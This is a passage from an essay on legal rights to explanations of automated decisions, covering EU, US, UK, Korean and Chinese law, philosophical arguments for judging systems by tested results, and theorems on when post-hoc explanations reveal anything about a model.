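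In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of the mechanism behind an automated decision and of the result, based on Article 15 of the GDPR. The court reasoned that the right exists to help people express their point of view and contest a decision, as Article 22 allows, which they cannot do unless they understand the reasons for it.

The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can see which of her data the system used and how. Sending her a complicated formula does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed account of every step. The system's complexity does not remove the duty to explain it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

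That is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, and the ruling gives deployers a strong reason to adopt it. But the words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must also be faithful to how the decision was made, which the method alone can't ensure. If Dun & Bradstreet had calculated a counterfactual from the favourable profile it sent CK, the statement would have been clear and concise but irrelevant to her refusal.

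How could CK find out whether an explanation was faithful? The expert's answer was to show her other people's scores, which raises problems of privacy and trade secrecy. The judges set out a procedure for these:

1. A controller that believes the information includes trade secrets or other people's protected data must hand it to the data protection authority or a court.
2. The authority or court weighs the competing interests in that particular case.
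3. It then decides how much the affected person may see.

Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The judges held that a national law cannot fix the outcome in advance. As a result, the affected person gets an explanation she can follow, and an institution with access to the details can check whether it is true.

### Decisions that people and systems make together

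Many decisions remain outside Article 22 because an employee sees a score but makes the decision herself. Newer EU laws try to cover these decisions.

The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 has applied since 20 November 2026. Under its Article 18(8), a consumer can demand human intervention from the lender whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. She can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her point of view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. The lender has these duties even if someone else calculated the score. For a consumer in OQ's position, showing that automated processing was involved is simpler than proving that the lender drew strongly on SCHUFA's score. But the directive covers only consumer credit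 and takes effect through each country's legislation.

The AI Act reaches further. It sets duties for "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists the uses that normally count. They include systems for hiring and managing workers, admitting and assessing students, deciding on public benefits, scoring credit, and pricing life and health insurance, as well as some used by police, border officials and courts. Five articles matter most here:

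| Article | Who owes the duty | To whom | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system whose output the deployer can interpret, with instructions covering its accuracy and limits |
| 14 | Provider | The deployer's reviewers | A design that lets them understand, override and stop the system, and guard against over-reliance |
| 26 | Deployer | Affected people, workers and its own reviewers | Notice that a high-risk system is in use, and reviewers with competence, training and authority |
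| 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of credit and insurance scoring | The regulator | An assessment of effects on fundamental rights before first use |
| 86 | Deployer | Affected people who ask | The role the system played and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 depends on Article 13, because a hospital or employer that has bought a system can explain the system's role in a decision only if the provider has supplied the necessary information. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A borrower would normally rely on the credit directive or the GDPR, but a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected after reading an automated ranking would need Article 86.

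Its reach is still limited. Annex III does not list the screening of private tenants, so someone refused a flat over a criminal record check, as Arroyo's son was, would probably have no claim under it. A provider may also classify its own system as exempt if it judges that the system poses no significant risk. A regulator can overturn that classification and fine a provider that used it to evade the rules.

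Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the start of the AI Act's Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Those sections include Articles 13, 14, 26 and 27. The EU delayed them because, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, technical standards were late, countries had been slow to set up their authorities, and keeping the old date would have raised costs too much.

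The Omnibus did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, shows that everything without a special date applies from 2 August 2026, so on the plain wording people already have the right in Article 86. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't start until December 2027. A deployer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before then. An affected person could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers who wanted to delay the right could have said so. The reply fits the text better, but the amended Act does not settle the question, so until a court does, a rejected job applicant can invoke Article 86 but can't be sure of winning.

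The Omnibus did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. It is part of a larger package that the Commission published in November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A separate proposal in that package would amend Article 22 to let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would make the contract exception much easier to use, but the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision would remain.

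### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The United States has no general law on automated decisions, but its duty to explain credit refusals is older than the European rules. Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision. A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. The notice must either state the reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. Under the regulation that implements the Act, the lender can't simply say that she failed to reach the required score. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, a second law entitles her to know which agency supplied the report and to see the score and the main factors that lowered it.

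The official commentary on the regulation suggests ways to pick the reasons. In one, the lender compares the applicant with people who only just qualified, and reports the factors on which she fell furthest behind them. Take the invented applicant who uses 90% of her credit, has missed two payments and earns 30,000. Suppose that people who just qualify use 60% of their credit, have missed one payment and earn 40,000 on average. In log-odds, the differences are:

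- missed payments: 0.6 × (2 − 1) = 0.60
- credit in use: 1.5 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.45
- income: −0.03 × (30 − 40) = 0.30

Her letter would put missed payments first. Kim and Routledge's formula put credit use first because it didn't compare her with anyone else. This method is a form of attribution, and it is easy to calculate for a simple scorecard. The law doesn't require the lender to say how much any factor would have to change, so she would learn what went wrong but not what would be enough to fix it. A European lender following the judges' suggestion in CK's case would do roughly the opposite, telling her what change would be enough but not what went wrong.

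States and cities have begun to regulate other decisions:

- Colorado passed the broadest state law in 2024. It required deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to carry out impact assessments. Legislators postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law drops those two duties and concentrates on notice, an explanation after an unfavourable decision, correction of wrong data and human review.
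- California's privacy regulations give people similar rights from 1 January 2027 when a business uses technology to replace, or largely replace, human judgement in decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and health care. The business must give notice beforehand and explain on request how the system used the person's data to produce its output. People can opt out, with exceptions, one of which covers businesses that offer an appeal to a human reviewer. Trade secrets are exempt from disclosure.
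- New York City has enforced a law on hiring tools since July 2023. An employer must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten working days before using the tool.

New York's auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The law also covers only sex, race and ethnicity. Kyle Behm, whose bipolar disorder seems to have counted against him in personality tests, could not have learned from such an audit how the tests treated disabled people.

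### Britain, South Korea and China

Britain inherited the GDPR but has since loosened its limits on automated decisions. Since February 2026, organisations have generally been able to make significant decisions by automated means alone without meeting one of the three exceptions. The old restrictions now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. People can still obtain information about a decision, make representations, demand human intervention and contest the result. These rules cover any significant decision made without "meaningful" human involvement, so having a reviewer merely approve whatever the system recommends should not exempt it.

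By contrast, South Korea's data protection law has, since March 2024, let people demand an explanation of a fully automated decision, and refuse the decision if it seriously affects their rights or duties. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, adds duties for "high-impact" uses such as loan screening and hiring. Operators must plan how to explain results and the main criteria behind them, but only as far as is technically feasible. The CJEU made no such exception in CK's case, ruling that complexity did not excuse a failure to explain.

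China's data protection law of 2021 also lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them, and refuse decisions made solely by machine. It forbids companies to use such systems to charge people unreasonably different prices. Under separate rules, services whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion must file details with the internet regulator. This gives the state much more detailed knowledge of the systems than the public has.

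### What an individual explanation cannot reveal

In the 1980s, a British medical school used a program to sort applications. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts that it had learned from past admissions and reproduced their bias against women and people with an immigrant background. An applicant who knew only that the school had turned her down could not have seen this pattern. Regulators have several tools besides individual explanations, and each answers a different question:

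| Tool | Who can use it | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual explanation | Affected person | Why she got this result | Patterns across many people |
| Public register | Anyone | Which systems exist and what they are for | How any one case went |
| Impact assessment | Deployer and regulator | What harm the deployer expected and planned for | Harm nobody foresaw |
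| Audit | Auditor, and the public if published | How the system performs across groups | Why it refused a particular person |
| Human oversight | Reviewer | Facts the system missed in one case | Errors the reviewer can't see |
| Event log | Investigator | What happened, and in what order | Whether the rule was a good one |

A register is the simplest of these, and other forms of scrutiny often depend on it because journalists and campaigners can't ask about a system they have never heard of. Britain's central government departments must publish records of their algorithmic tools, describing what each one does and how staff use it. A similar record might have helped the Australians wrongly accused of owing welfare debts.

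Impact assessments make deployers consider a system's consequences before they use it. Article 27 of the AI Act requires them to describe who the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain. Providers must prepare a separate technical file for regulators. According to the version of the Act that Osborne Clarke marked up, this file must state what the system optimises for, what its parameters contribute and which trade-offs the designers made. It therefore shows regulators the design choices that Cofone and Strandburg's argument is largely about. This would not satisfy Lazar, who thinks the powerful owe explanations to their whole community, because the file does not go to the public.

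Unlike the other tools, human oversight can change a decision immediately. It also depends on those tools, because a reviewer needs more information than a score. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that people without the time, context or skills to judge a case may simply approve the computer's answer. Article 26 requires deployers to choose reviewers with competence, training and authority, but it sets no minimum review time for each case.

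Event logs are most useful when a system acts instead of recommending, as an automated vehicle does. If a car on automated lane keeping hits a cyclist, a list of the features that influenced the steering would mean little to her. She first needs to know whether the car or its driver was in control. UN Regulation No. 157 requires cars with this function to carry a recorder. It stores the time whenever the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre, and it distinguishes between reasons for switching off. An investigator can use the record to establish whether the car prompted the driver to take over and how long the driver had to respond.

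Investigators need the sensor data and a way to rerun the software to find out why it failed to recognise the cyclist, because the log would not show this. They need similar records for loans. If a lender records the applicant's data, the model version and the threshold in use that day, an investigator can repeat the calculation years later. If it doesn't, replacing the model may destroy the only means of checking an old decision.

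The AI Act also gives regulators powers to investigate. For AI built into very large online platforms, for example, the EU's AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to give access to its system and explain it, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until it complies. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain the documents that companies must keep on high-risk systems. Since the Omnibus, they request these documents through the market regulator, though they can still ask a company directly where other laws allow it.

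### Trade secrets

New York City assigns children to schools with a matching algorithm that uses priority rules and random numbers. Officials have not told families how the process works. Cofone and Strandburg report that officials defend this by citing trade secrecy and the risk that parents might game the system.

The economic case for trade secrets is that nobody will invest in a better product if competitors can copy it for free. Cofone and Strandburg argue that this argument hardly applies to systems a government builds for itself, since the public has already paid for them and there is no market to protect. It is also weak when a government orders a custom system, because the price can include the cost of development. It is strongest for a firm that sells the same product to many customers, as credit agencies do. Even then, being first to market or holding a patent or copyright may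 protect the investment well enough.

They add that secrecy may protect a scoring system for far longer than the investment in it justifies. Trade secrets normally have a limited life because competitors can buy a product and take it apart, but a scoring system runs on its owner's computers, where nobody outside can examine it.

The CJEU's procedure answers much of this objection, since it lets a firm protect a real secret without blocking all scrutiny. But the procedure is slow, and a firm that claims secrecy in bad faith benefits from the delay. CK obtained a final decision in her favour in October 2019, and in February 2025 the courts were still working out what she was entitled to see. Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long. Regulators can help by deciding in advance what firms of a given kind must disclose, so that each applicant does not have to start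 the process again.

### Gaming and cost

People game a decision system when they make themselves look more deserving than they are. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure causes serious gaming only if four conditions all hold: the system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what it is meant to measure, the disclosure concerns something people can change, changing it is worth the effort, and the change improves their result without making them more deserving.

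Credit use can meet all four conditions. An applicant might borrow from a relative, clear her card the day before she applies and run it up again the following week. A steady cut in spending meets only three, because it actually makes her a safer borrower. The designers' choices about the system's goal and training data fail the second condition, because applicants cannot change them. A deployer therefore has little reason to hide those choices on this ground, and it can show an auditor the parts that people could exploit instead of publishing them.

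Counterfactual explanations weaken one part of this argument. Cofone and Strandburg observe that complex systems are hard to game because people can't tell which combination of changes would work. But people can learn this from a good counterfactual explanation, so the better a deployer explains its decisions, the less it can rely on complexity to prevent gaming. The danger is greatest where people are actively trying to deceive the system. EU lawmakers seem to agree, since Annex III covers credit scoring but leaves out systems that detect financial fraud.

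Cost is the objection that has most influenced recent legislation, as the EU's postponement and Colorado's retreat show. It is a stronger argument against some duties than others. A full impact assessment requires skilled staff and may take a small firm as much work as a large one. Zuiderveen Borgesius thought in 2018 that uses of AI varied too much for one set of rules, and recommended rules for each sector. The credit laws support his view, because a lender can comply with a short, specific list of duties much more easily than with a general demand for transparency.

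Giving individual reasons for decisions probably costs less than opponents suggest. American lenders have had to do it for about fifty years, during which automated credit scoring spread through the whole industry. Disclosing error profiles should cost even less for a deployer that already measures its mistakes. A deployer that has never measured them would face a new expense, but it would also be using the system without knowing how often it is wrong.

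## The case for testing results instead of explaining decisions

Some philosophers think error rates matter more than explanations. In their view, deployers should have to show that their systems give accurate and fair results, but people are rarely owed an explanation as well. A lender, for example, could publish how often its decisions are wrong without explaining any of its refusals.

### Three versions of the right

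In *No right to an explanation*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg separate several things that people might mean by such a right. They regard three versions as the most plausible and popular:

- a right to an explanation of one specific bureaucratic decision
- a right based on public reason, the idea that those in power must justify their rules in terms that citizens could reasonably accept
- a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system of automated decisions

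They argue that these rights are either superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way to achieve their purpose than some other measure.

Examples of all three problems are easy to find. Carmen Arroyo needed to see the criminal record behind her son's refusal, so a right to see the file would have been enough, without an explanation of the filter. A lender that uses a large neural network may be unable to explain a score in a way that is both complete and understandable. A table of admission rates by sex and background would have revealed more about the bias in the British medical school's program than any number of individual explanations.

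Karlan and Kugelberg also argue that defenders of the right are inconsistent, because they demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable decisions in social and scientific policy. Karlan and Kugelberg see no good reason for the difference.

Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision about an individual was unjustified. Suppose a lender's model is accurate overall and an applicant's file is correct, but the model treats her six months of parental leave as a sign of unstable work. Neither her file nor a table of error rates would show this. They think such cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

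It is hard to see how anyone could know that mistakes only an explanation can reveal are rare, because nobody can count them where deployers give no explanations. Their rarity may also matter less than it seems, because on Vredenburgh's account, rights depend on how many people share an interest, not how often somebody damages it. Every applicant has an interest in being able to catch such a mistake, even if few will suffer one. The objection works better as a point about cost, since explaining every decision to catch a few errors could be a poor use of money if spending the same amount on better testing would prevent more.

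### Asking a machine for its reasons

The philosopher Elanor Taylor begins with why people want explanations. They want openness, a way to check decisions for fairness, some control over their own lives, and warning of wider harm to society. She then asks what an explanation would have to contain to provide these things.

A minimal explanation names a difference maker, a factor without which the decision would have gone the other way. Taylor argues that this is often too little. Suppose a bank refuses someone a mortgage because she has no long-term loan history. The bank may count loan history because it shows how responsibly people use credit, or only because it is correlated with wealth. The difference maker is the same either way, but the second policy is arguably less fair and could entrench existing inequality. Similarly, YouTube may recommend a conspiracy video because it resembles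 what a viewer watched before. This explanation makes the recommendation sound harmless because it omits that people who watch such videos are especially likely to keep watching for hours.

To tell these cases apart, people need what Taylor calls a reason explanation, which gives the motive or justification for letting a factor count. She sees three obstacles to a right to such explanations:

1. Difference makers may not be reliably available for complex systems. It doesn't help if an ideal observer could find them in principle, because actual people need them.
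2. An automated system has no motives. Asking it for reasons is like asking a cloud why it rained.
3. Providing the reasons would open companies and agencies to far more scrutiny than anyone ever applied to actuaries or bank managers. Taylor doesn't think this is an objection in itself, but it means the case for the right has to be very strong.

She therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their results. If a system consistently favours the rich or leads to racist sentencing, that is enough to condemn it, however it works internally. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face instead of what misogynists think.

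The first obstacle is the least convincing for decisions based on recorded features. Huang and Grote cite work showing that counterfactual explanations can capture difference makers under certain conditions. The second obstacle is real, but it mainly shows that people should direct their questions to the deployer. The bank chose what the model predicts and which data it uses, and the bank can explain those choices. Taylor allows that a system may reflect its owner's reasons, but replies that companies usually hide those reasons too. Disclosure laws can end that kind of opacity.

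Taylor admits it is unclear how well a focus on results would serve each of the original purposes. This approach seems to work best for fairness and social harm, which are largely matters of statistics. It does much less to give people control over their lives. For example, Vaassen's imaginary GOV-1 would pass almost any test of its results and still leave a student unable to plan for a government job.

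### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known argument for testing, which draws on medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Patients were right to take both, because experience and trials showed that they helped.

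London also gives cases in which relying on a plausible explanation harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the disease less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but in one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who were given beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had higher rates of cancer and death than the comparison group. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is poor, as it often is in medicine, developers should not give up accuracy to make a system explainable. Lower accuracy would mean more missed diagnoses and needless tests for patients.

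The hardest case for his argument is a study by Rich Caruana and colleagues, which advocates of readable models often cite. A neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die rated those with asthma as lower risk than other patients, because hospitals were sending them straight to intensive care and the extra care kept them alive. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide whom to send home, patients could have died. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight for asthma.

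London replies that the network's prediction was right for patients who received the usual care. The mistake would have been to use it for a different decision, and the remedy is to test a system on the exact decision it will be used for. This is a fair reply, but ordinary tests would not have been enough. Checking the network against the hospital's records would have confirmed that asthma patients rarely died, because the records came from patients who had received intensive care. The only test that would have exposed the danger was a trial of the new way of allocating care, which could itself have put patients at risk. Reading the model was a safer way to find the problem.

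Lending decisions are also hard to test, because a lender never sees whether the people it refuses would have repaid. The equivalent of a drug trial would be to approve some of them at random. Suppose the invented lender, which refuses anyone with more than a 10% chance of default, lends to 200 people it would normally refuse, whose average risk its model puts at 30%. If about 60 default, the model's estimate for the group is right. If only 16 default, their average risk is 8%, and the lender has been turning away good customers. But if the estimate is right and a default costs nine times what a good loan earns, the trial costs the lender 60 × 9 − 140 = 400 times the profit on one loan. Drug companies pay for trials because they can't sell the drug otherwise, but few lenders would run this one unless a regulator made them.

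The comparison with medicine is also limited because lenders and applicants can want different things. A doctor and a patient both want the patient to get better, so a trial that measures health measures what both care about. A lender judges a policy partly by its profit, and a profitable policy may still harm an applicant.

### How a track record justifies trust

London's argument fits reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. For example, someone can be justified in believing a thermometer without knowing how it works. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma applied reliabilism to medical AI in 2021. According to *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026), they hold that a doctor may trust the chemotherapy dose that a reliable system recommends, even if nobody can explain the recommendation.

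They judge reliability by expert knowledge and sound research methods as well as test scores. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on a technical test but would still be unreliable in this sense, because experts have good reason to think that facial structure does not indicate criminality.

In 2020, Maya Krishnan extended the argument to discrimination. An investigator can check whether a system treats groups differently by comparing its results for those groups, and some techniques can reduce the differences without requiring anyone to understand the model.

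To measure reliability, developers set aside some cases during training and then see how often the model gets them wrong. Huang and Grote note that the error rate on these cases is a good guide to the error rate in use if there are enough of them and if they come from the same population as the people the system will judge. The model's opacity makes no difference. For an observed error rate e on n randomly chosen cases, the usual margin of error is about

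1.96 × √( e(1 − e) / n )

If a test finds a 10% error rate among 1,000 applicants, the margin of error is 1.9 percentage points. If only 50 of them are recent immigrants, the margin for that group at the same error rate is 8.3 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 18%. Tests therefore give the weakest assurance to people in small groups.

Buijsman thinks explanations matter, but he argues that even sceptics who care only about results should consider the accuracy of the final decisions, which people often make. He cites an experiment in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those helped by a system that was 86% accurate were right 53.9% of the time, slightly less than the 55.5% of a group without help. When they disagreed with the system, they usually kept their own answer. A regulator who had tested only the software would have expected far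 better decisions.

This objection is as much a reason for wider tests as for explanations. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still produces better decisions despite all the difficulties people have in using it, an argument based on results gives no reason to reject it.

### When explaining makes decisions worse

Cordasco and Véliz argue that explanations can reduce accuracy, even when they are true and open to checking, if decision-makers are still discovering the right criteria. For example, the best officers at a foundation that funds early research might have learned from experience to spot promising projects without being able to fully say how. If the foundation makes them justify every refusal in terms an outsider can check, they may rely instead on things that are easy to verify, such as the number of papers an applicant has published. Their explanations would be true, because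 they would be counting papers, but they would choose worse projects.

The argument has little force where a rule already settles the criteria, as it does for most welfare benefits. An official can tell a claimant which condition she failed without losing any accuracy. The argument also raises a problem for replacing explanation with testing, because if the foundation is still discovering what makes a project good, it doesn't yet know what result to test its officers against. So the decisions that are hardest to explain accurately may also be the hardest to test.

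### Are machines held to a higher standard than people?

Society lets judges and recruiters make decisions even though they often can't say what really influenced them. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics of opaque systems hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. A loan officer may warm to a well-dressed applicant within seconds and afterwards cite his income as the reason for approving the loan. When people explain decisions, they give practical reasons based on what they believed and wanted, and nobody asks what went on in their brains. Zerilli and colleagues do not oppose a right to explanation, but they think machines should have to give the same kind of explanation as people. They think that requiring an account of a machine's inner workings could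 keep useful systems out of the fields that need them most.

Psychological research gives this some support. In an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, participants looked at photographs of two faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to justify their choice. Most didn't notice, and sincerely gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people worry more about opaque algorithms than about people because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

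Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a stricter standard for machines. They cite the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. An automatic control system received a false reading from a faulty sensor and pushed the plane's nose down. Investigators needed to know that the design relied on a single sensor, which a human-style explanation, such as that the system "believed" the nose was too high, would leave out. Engineers can inspect and change a design in ways that nobody can with a brain, so they have more responsibility for it. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that some networks combine their inputs into quantities that match nothing in ordinary language. For those networks, an explanation of the design may be the only one available.

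Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that the comparison overlooks what people do after they give a reason. A recruiter who says she rejected someone for lack of experience has made a commitment. If she hires an equally inexperienced candidate the next day, colleagues will call her inconsistent, so she has grounds to make her later decisions fit the reason she gave. Even if the reason was false, it can become true of her future decisions. A separate explanation method has no such effect on the model it describes. If it attributes a prediction of reoffending to age when the model used ethnicity, the model will keep using ethnicity until a programmer notices.

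Peters draws on follow-ups to the experiments on faces. When participants chose again between the same pictures, they tended to pick the one they had been tricked into defending. In a similar study of political opinions, the false opinions people had accepted as their own were still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for them.

These findings show that giving reasons can entrench an attitude. They are weaker evidence that a recruiter will apply her stated rule to future candidates, and Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent. A commitment about future cases also does nothing for the candidate she has already rejected. Organisations can make similar commitments, as when a lender using a model promises to approve anyone who meets the condition in a counterfactual explanation. A readable model goes further, since the rule the deployer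 publishes decides every case.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that people and machines are equally opaque, and still defends a stricter standard for machines. Human minds evolved slowly and resemble one another, so their hidden workings fail in familiar ways. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data, so they may discriminate in ways that nobody has seen before or is looking for. This is a good reason to be more cautious about machines, but not necessarily to require explanations. Regulators ask for more trials of a new type of drug, whether or not anyone can explain how it works.

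One could also answer the charge of a double standard by expecting more of people, as Vredenburgh does when she says the right to an explanation covers decisions made without computers too.

### What a track record leaves out

A system that is right 95% of the time and makes 100,000 decisions a year gets 5,000 of them wrong. Its track record is a good reason for a bank to use it, but doesn't help any of those 5,000 people. Huang and Grote distinguish justifying the use of a model, which depends on its overall performance, from contesting a decision, which depends on what happened in one case. The burden of proof also shifts from developers, who have to show that a model is reliable, to the affected person, who has to find the error in her own case. Buijsman adds that she may accept every fact in her file and still object to the conclusion the system drew from them, and she could not tell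 from her data or the error rate what to argue against.

A model's error rate can also change when the population does. Suppose a lender's model is wrong about 5% of employees and 30% of self-employed people. If one applicant in ten is self-employed, the overall error rate is 7.5%. If a recession raises that share to four in ten, the error rate doubles to 15%, although nobody has altered the model. The lender may not notice for years, because borrowers take time to default. Huang and Grote report that some researchers use explanation techniques to detect such failures, while others consider these techniques only a sanity check and prefer tools that flag cases unlike those the model learned from.

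Other failures come from situations that testers never thought to include. Tesla's driving software once mistook a full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the highway. Engineers could guess the cause from the moon's colour and shape without any explanation method. But Buijsman argues that many errors are subtler, and that better understanding why a system fails might help engineers make more targeted repairs.

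The hardest part of testing results is deciding what counts as a good one. Developers often can't measure what they care about, so they predict something easier to record. One well-known American system used the cost of patients' health care to judge how much care they needed. But a patient who can't get to a doctor costs very little, however ill she is. The system could score well on a test that compared its predictions with actual costs and still overlook the people who most needed help.

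Britain had a similar dispute in 2020, when automated calculations replaced school exams during the pandemic. The calculations took each school's expected performance into account, so students at weaker schools received lower grades. Such a system could match schools' usual results almost perfectly and still be unfair to an excellent student at a weak school. More data would not resolve the disagreement, because it is about what grades are for. An explanation of one student's grade might reveal the problem, but a plain statement of what the system was built to predict would also reveal it.

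### What the sceptics would have regulators do

London would have regulators treat medical AI much as they treat drugs:

1. They approve a system for a specific task, as they license a drug for a specific condition, and discourage other uses.
2. Developers test it on data from varied places and patients, and look for the conditions in which its accuracy breaks down.
3. Before doctors rely on it, a trial compares it with current practice and measures results that matter to patients.
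4. Where people do the same task, researchers test them too.
5. Audits continue after approval, because clinical practice changes.

Lawyers who are less hostile to explanation have reached partly similar conclusions. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, keep a place for individual rights but warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive information that looks like a remedy but changes nothing. They want more use of impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act on users' behalf. Gillis and Simons, in *Explanation &lt; Justification*, argue that the kind of explanation the law requires should depend on who has to justify what to whom. They want institutions to justify their design choices to regulators and other public bodies instead of explaining each output to an individual.

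Testing depends on disclosure as much as the rival proposals do, because nobody outside a company can check its results without data on its decisions, their outcomes and the groups people belong to. Testing also needs consequences for a bad result, which New York's law on hiring tools lacks. London's comparison with drugs implies that a regulator could refuse or withdraw approval.

People whose cases were decided wrongly still need a remedy. One possible remedy that requires no explanation is a fresh decision by a different method, which rejected candidates could demand in Vaassen's story about GOV-1. A second method that is about as accurate as the first but makes different mistakes will catch many of the errors, whereas a hurried employee who sees the original score will probably repeat them. Buijsman proposes keeping opaque systems in a supporting role, so that the person who decides can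 explain the decision without referring to the system's output. For example, a doctor might use software to draw attention to part of a scan, then base the diagnosis on what she sees there herself. The patient gets reasons that the doctor can defend, but deployers save much less time and money than they hoped to by automating.

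## Do explanations say anything true about the model?

Defenders and critics of after-the-fact explanations disagree first about whether these explanations reveal anything reliable about an opaque model. Some of what the explanations state is easy to confirm. If a lender tells an applicant that she would have got her loan with an income of €45,000, anyone with access to the model can enter that figure and check. But she will probably conclude more, for instance that €46,000 would be enough too. Günther and colleagues have proved theorems about when an explanation can support any conclusion about cases other than the one it describes.

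### What an explanation rules out

Their framework compares two sets of models. An applicant starts with some background knowledge, such as the fact that the lender uses a decision tree. Her score rules out every tree that would have scored her differently, leaving the prediction set, F<sub>predict</sub>. The explanation may rule out more trees, leaving the explanation set, F<sub>explain</sub>.

A smaller set is not enough to make an explanation useful. The slope of a decision tree's output is zero almost everywhere, because the output is flat between its jumps. Learning that the slope is zero at her own income rules out trees that jump at exactly that point, but tells the applicant nothing about how the model treats anybody else. Günther and colleagues therefore pick other people at random and consider every pattern of scores that the models in each set could give them. The explanation is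 informative if, for a large enough sample, it has some chance of excluding a pattern:

Pr<sub>S</sub>( F<sub>explain</sub>|<sub>S</sub> ⊊ F<sub>predict</sub>|<sub>S</sub> ) > 0

S is the random sample, and F|<sub>S</sub> is the collection of score patterns that the models in F could produce on it.

Suppose an applicant's score depends only on her income. She scores 0.40, and the explanation is a gradient, the slope of the model's output at her income, which is 0.02 per extra thousand euros. If the score rose in a straight line, someone earning ten thousand euros more would score 0.60. But if she knows only that the curve is smooth, she can't rule out any score for that person, because the curve could bend sharply just above her own income.

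A limit on the slope would not make the explanation informative. If the slope never exceeds 0.03 in either direction, the richer person scores between 0.10 and 0.70. That range follows from the limit alone, and the reported slope of 0.02 doesn't narrow it, because the curve could change direction immediately. The applicant needs a limit on curvature, which is how fast the slope itself can change. If the slope changes by at most 0.001 for each thousand euros, the score can differ from the straight-line estimate by at most

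½ × 0.001 × 10² = 0.05

The richer person then scores between 0.55 and 0.65. The invented lender approves scores of 0.62 or higher, so the explanation is now informative but still doesn't show whether ten thousand more would be enough.

The theorems follow the same pattern for all four kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function, even one with a limited slope, or any polynomial | Slope and curvature are both limited, or the polynomial has limited degree and coefficients |
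| SHAP | A tree of any depth, or a sum of one-feature trees of any depth | The tree has limited depth |
| Anchor | A tree of any depth, when the rule has exceptions | The tree has limited depth, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | A tree of any depth or any continuous function, when the explanation is just some accepted case | The tree has limited depth, or the counterfactual is certain to be the nearest one |

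The SHAP result covers additive models, where SHAP works best. In these models, each attribution is exactly the height of one feature's curve at the applicant's value, minus the curve's average. But if the curve can jump anywhere, one point on it gives no information about the rest. Someone who can read the additive model sees the whole curve, which is a strong argument for Rudin's preference for readable models.

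A nearest counterfactual shows an applicant which changes are too small, because everyone closer to her than that point must get the same decision as she did. It doesn't guarantee that larger changes will work, because an unrestricted model could approve an income of €45,000 and refuse €46,000. The usual search methods also don't guarantee that the counterfactual they find is the nearest one.

### How much the theorems prove

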